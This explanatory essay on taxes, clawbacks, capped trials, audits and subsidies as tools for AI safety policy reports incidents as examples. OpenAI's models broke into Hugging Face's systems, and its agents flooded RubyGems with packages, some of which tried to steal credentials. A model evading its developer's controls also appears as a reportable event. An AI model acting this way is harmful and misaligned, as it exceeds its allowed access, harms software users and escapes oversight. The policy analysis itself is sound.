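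Holmström and Milgrom's model also suggests giving the measurable and unmeasurable parts of a job to different people. A government could offer companies small prizes for better refusals and give university researchers grants to search for new dangers.

### Charging for harm

The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax could correct a market in which companies impose costs on other people. If each tonne of a factory's smoke does $40 of damage to its neighbours, the government charges $40 a tonne. The factory then cuts every tonne it can cut for less than $40 and pays the tax on the rest, without the government having to tell it which filter to buy.

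To set such a tax, a government needs a defined harm, a cause and an amount. In their review of AI taxes, Faivre and Cen list the difficulties of measuring various harms. This table sorts some of them under those three needs, with a few additions:

| | Defined harm | Cause | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres' use of electricity and water | Higher bills and strained supplies nearby | Meters show total use, but not how much was for AI | Depends on the local grid and water supply |
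| Misinformation | False beliefs and time spent checking | Hard to trace to one answer or platform | No agreed value |
| Cyberattacks | Losses and repairs | Often unclear which model helped, if any | Victims can add up losses later, but forecasts are poor |
| Catastrophe | Mass death or loss of control | Perhaps clear afterwards | The probability is speculative |

Data centres most closely resemble Pigou's factory, but they have little to do with whether a model is safe. For most other harms, a government would have to tax a proxy, such as the amount of text a model produces. A developer would then pay the same tax on a birthday poem as on a fraudulent email of equal length, and could pay less by shortening its model's answers. A tax on computing power would also make safety tests more expensive.

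Faivre and Cen think some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be unsuitable for taxation. They also give two reasons to tax AI that don't require a price for each harm: to support people it leaves worse off, and to pay for regulators. American tobacco companies already pay fees that support the FDA's regulation of tobacco. A similar fee on large AI developers could pay for independent testing and incident investigations, and it would only need to raise enough to cover the regulator's budget. That seems a more realistic use of an AI tax today than pricing the danger of each model.

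### Taking tax benefits back

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety. In an earlier draft, under the names Eyal and Arbel, they also propose tax surcharges that rise in steps for AI that endangers the public. Such clawbacks have precedents, including one in American low-income housing, where owners can lose part of their tax credits if they break the rules on rents within 15 years. Inspectors can look up the rents to see whether an owner broke those rules, but a clawback for AI would need a definition of a safety failure.

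The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is an obvious candidate. It covers an event that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, lawmakers wrote the Act's categories of reportable incident with particular uses of AI in mind and did not adapt them when they added rules for general-purpose models. When OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the only category that plausibly fitted was harm to property. But property here seems to mean physical objects, and the models damaged none.

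The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU, but did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. A clawback based on EU reports would have punished OpenAI only for the incident it disclosed.

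California's law would be no better as a trigger, because it generally requires actual harm and a report needs little more than a date, a reason and a short description. LawAI recommends that California instead list observable events, such as a model evading its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not anyone is hurt. A tax authority would then have specific events to check for.

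Even with better definitions, companies would be tempted to conceal incidents. Suppose a company has received $10 million in credits, its engineers discover an incident, and there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out. Reporting the incident would cost the full $10 million, while concealing it would cost $2 million on average. The extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed $40 million before reporting became cheaper. A company that kept poor records might never discover the incident, so LawAI also wants companies to have a duty to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents.

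Incident counts are a poor measure of safety for the same reason. These figures are invented:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 12 | 3 |
| Share of incidents the company detects | 80% | 20% |
| Actual incidents | 15 | 15 |
| Conversations | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Actual incidents per billion conversations | 1.5 | 15 |

Company B reports a quarter as many incidents as Company A but is ten times as dangerous per conversation. A surcharge based on reported incidents would fall mainly on Company A.

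It would make more sense to take credits back from companies that hide incidents or fail to keep records, and not to punish those that report honestly. LawAI notes that aviation protects people from sanctions when they report incidents. A tax authority could enforce this rule without measuring how safe a company's model is.

### When the company cannot pay

A clawback can't recover more than the government gave, so a company with $10 million in credits would lose $10 million whether it caused $20 million of damage or $20 billion. Making the company liable for all the damage would be a much stronger deterrent, but the company still couldn't lose more than it is worth.

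Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A safeguard that costs $2 billion would halve that chance. Society should want the safeguard, because it prevents $5 billion of expected damage. But the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so the safeguard saves the company only $250 million. The company won't buy the safeguard, and a larger fine won't change its decision, because it already couldn't pay the smaller one. Lawyers and economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

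Charging in advance could solve this. If the government charged the company for the expected damage, the company would owe $10 billion without the safeguard and $5 billion with it, so it would spend the $2 billion on the safeguard. But someone would have to know that the chance of catastrophe was 1% and that the safeguard halved it, and nobody can measure either for such a rare event.

### A trial before a tax

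Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, compare taxes with direct regulation in a mathematical model. A single developer can first sell its AI to everyone or try it on a limited group. Later, it can expand or withdraw the product. The developer is more optimistic about the risks than the regulator, and the regulator can't tell how optimistic. Leaving out any harm to the developer itself, the AI is worth releasing if:

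value to a user − harm to that user ≥ number of people affected × harm to each from one more user

For example, in a city of a million people, a product might be worth $20 to each user and do that user $2 of harm. If each extra user costs every resident a thousandth of a cent, the harm to others is $10 per user, and the city should allow the product. If a trial shows that the harm to others is three times as large, or $30 per user, the city should withdraw it.

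Billing a developer for the actual damage would lead to the right decision if the developer and the regulator expected the same harm. But a developer that expects $5 of harm where the regulator expects $30 will go ahead with the release, because it expects a small bill. The regulator can prevent this by charging enough in advance to make the release unprofitable.

Even then, a simple tax leads to a trial of the wrong size. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it wants to include more people than the regulator thinks wise. To correct this exactly, the regulator would have to tax optimists more, but then every developer would pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose capping the number of people in the trial, then using the results to approve or forbid a full release. Every developer in the model wants at least that many people, so the cap works whatever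 the developer believes.

The case against taxes is therefore fairly narrow. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could work if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the right plan, though this would be the cap in another form. The advantage of regulation grows when companies can't pay for all the damage. In a version of their model where taxes can't exceed sales revenue, charging afterwards gets neither the trial nor the final release right, even if everyone agrees about the risks. Charging in advance gets only the final release right, while the cap and approval still work for both.

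These results use the regulator's beliefs to decide what is best for society. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same rule will block a good product and still count as efficient. The analysis also assumes that developers can reverse a release, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model's weights. In that case the regulator has to allow or forbid the release based on what it already believes.

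The two-stage rule doesn't require an agreed safety test beforehand, but it depends on harm being observable during the trial. Bad advice or fraud may show up among 10,000 users, but it is unreasonable to expect the same of a rare catastrophe or a harm that takes years to appear. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of such a trial, although Anthropic chose to run it and no regulator set its size.

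### Audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy compares three other policies using a model of businesses that share one developer's AI. In the model, both the developer and the businesses can pay for safety training, and the businesses bear the cost of accidents.

Suppose each business wants protection worth 1,000 training examples. The developer provides the equivalent of 300, so the business adds 700. If an audit or a subsidy raises the developer's contribution to 500, the business cuts its own to 500, and the product is no safer. To improve safety, the government would have to push the developer above 1,000, set a standard for the finished product, or change what the business gains from safety.

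Fines and subsidies can both do the last of these. In a simple case of the model, either doubling the cost of an accident or halving the price of the business's safety training would raise the total to about 1,410.

| Policy | Effect on companies' profits | What the government must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Audits against a minimum standard | Strict standards lower them, and companies may give up the AI | How safe the model or product is |
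| Fines for accidents | Lower | Accidents, and who caused them |
| Subsidies | Higher, at public expense | Spending on safety |

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, so the auditor always knows whether a product meets the standard. The results for audits therefore hold only if safety can be observed, and those for fines hold only if accidents can be observed. Subsidies need only a record of spending, but firms could relabel other spending as safety work, as they can with research credits. The model's main measure of welfare doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers.

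### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Some subsidies can reduce safety even if nobody cheats. In the model of an AI race by Jensen, mentioned in the previous section, developers divide their computing power between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can also make its system harder to keep safe:

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

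A and α describe how productive safety work is, and θ (theta) describes how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Suppose computing becomes cheaper and a developer uses four times as much for both safety and performance. If safety work and performance each grow with the square root of computing, the extra safety work doubles the odds of avoiding disaster. Performance also doubles, which divides those odds by 2^θ.

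A developer that started with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster would end up with about 93% if θ were 0.5, but 86% if θ were 1.5. If all developers are identical, cheaper computing makes everyone less safe whenever θ is above 1 in this example. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI, or whether one number could describe it.

A modest discount for only one developer may push its rival to cut corners to keep up. A very large one can put the favoured developer so far ahead that it no longer has to hurry and can spend heavily on safety. In many of the settings Jensen tried, subsidising the developer that was less afraid of disaster was safer than subsidising the more careful one. The discount eased the pressure on the reckless developer, and its more careful rival was less willing to cut corners in response.

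Jensen found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of numbers, so they are not mathematically proven. The result about very large subsidies also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If a more powerful system is worth more in itself, the favoured developer might keep racing.

The government in Jensen's model doesn't have to measure safety, but it must know how productive and how careful each developer is before it chooses whom to help. A real government would have to rely partly on what developers said about themselves, and they would have a reason to slant their answers because they would all want the discount.
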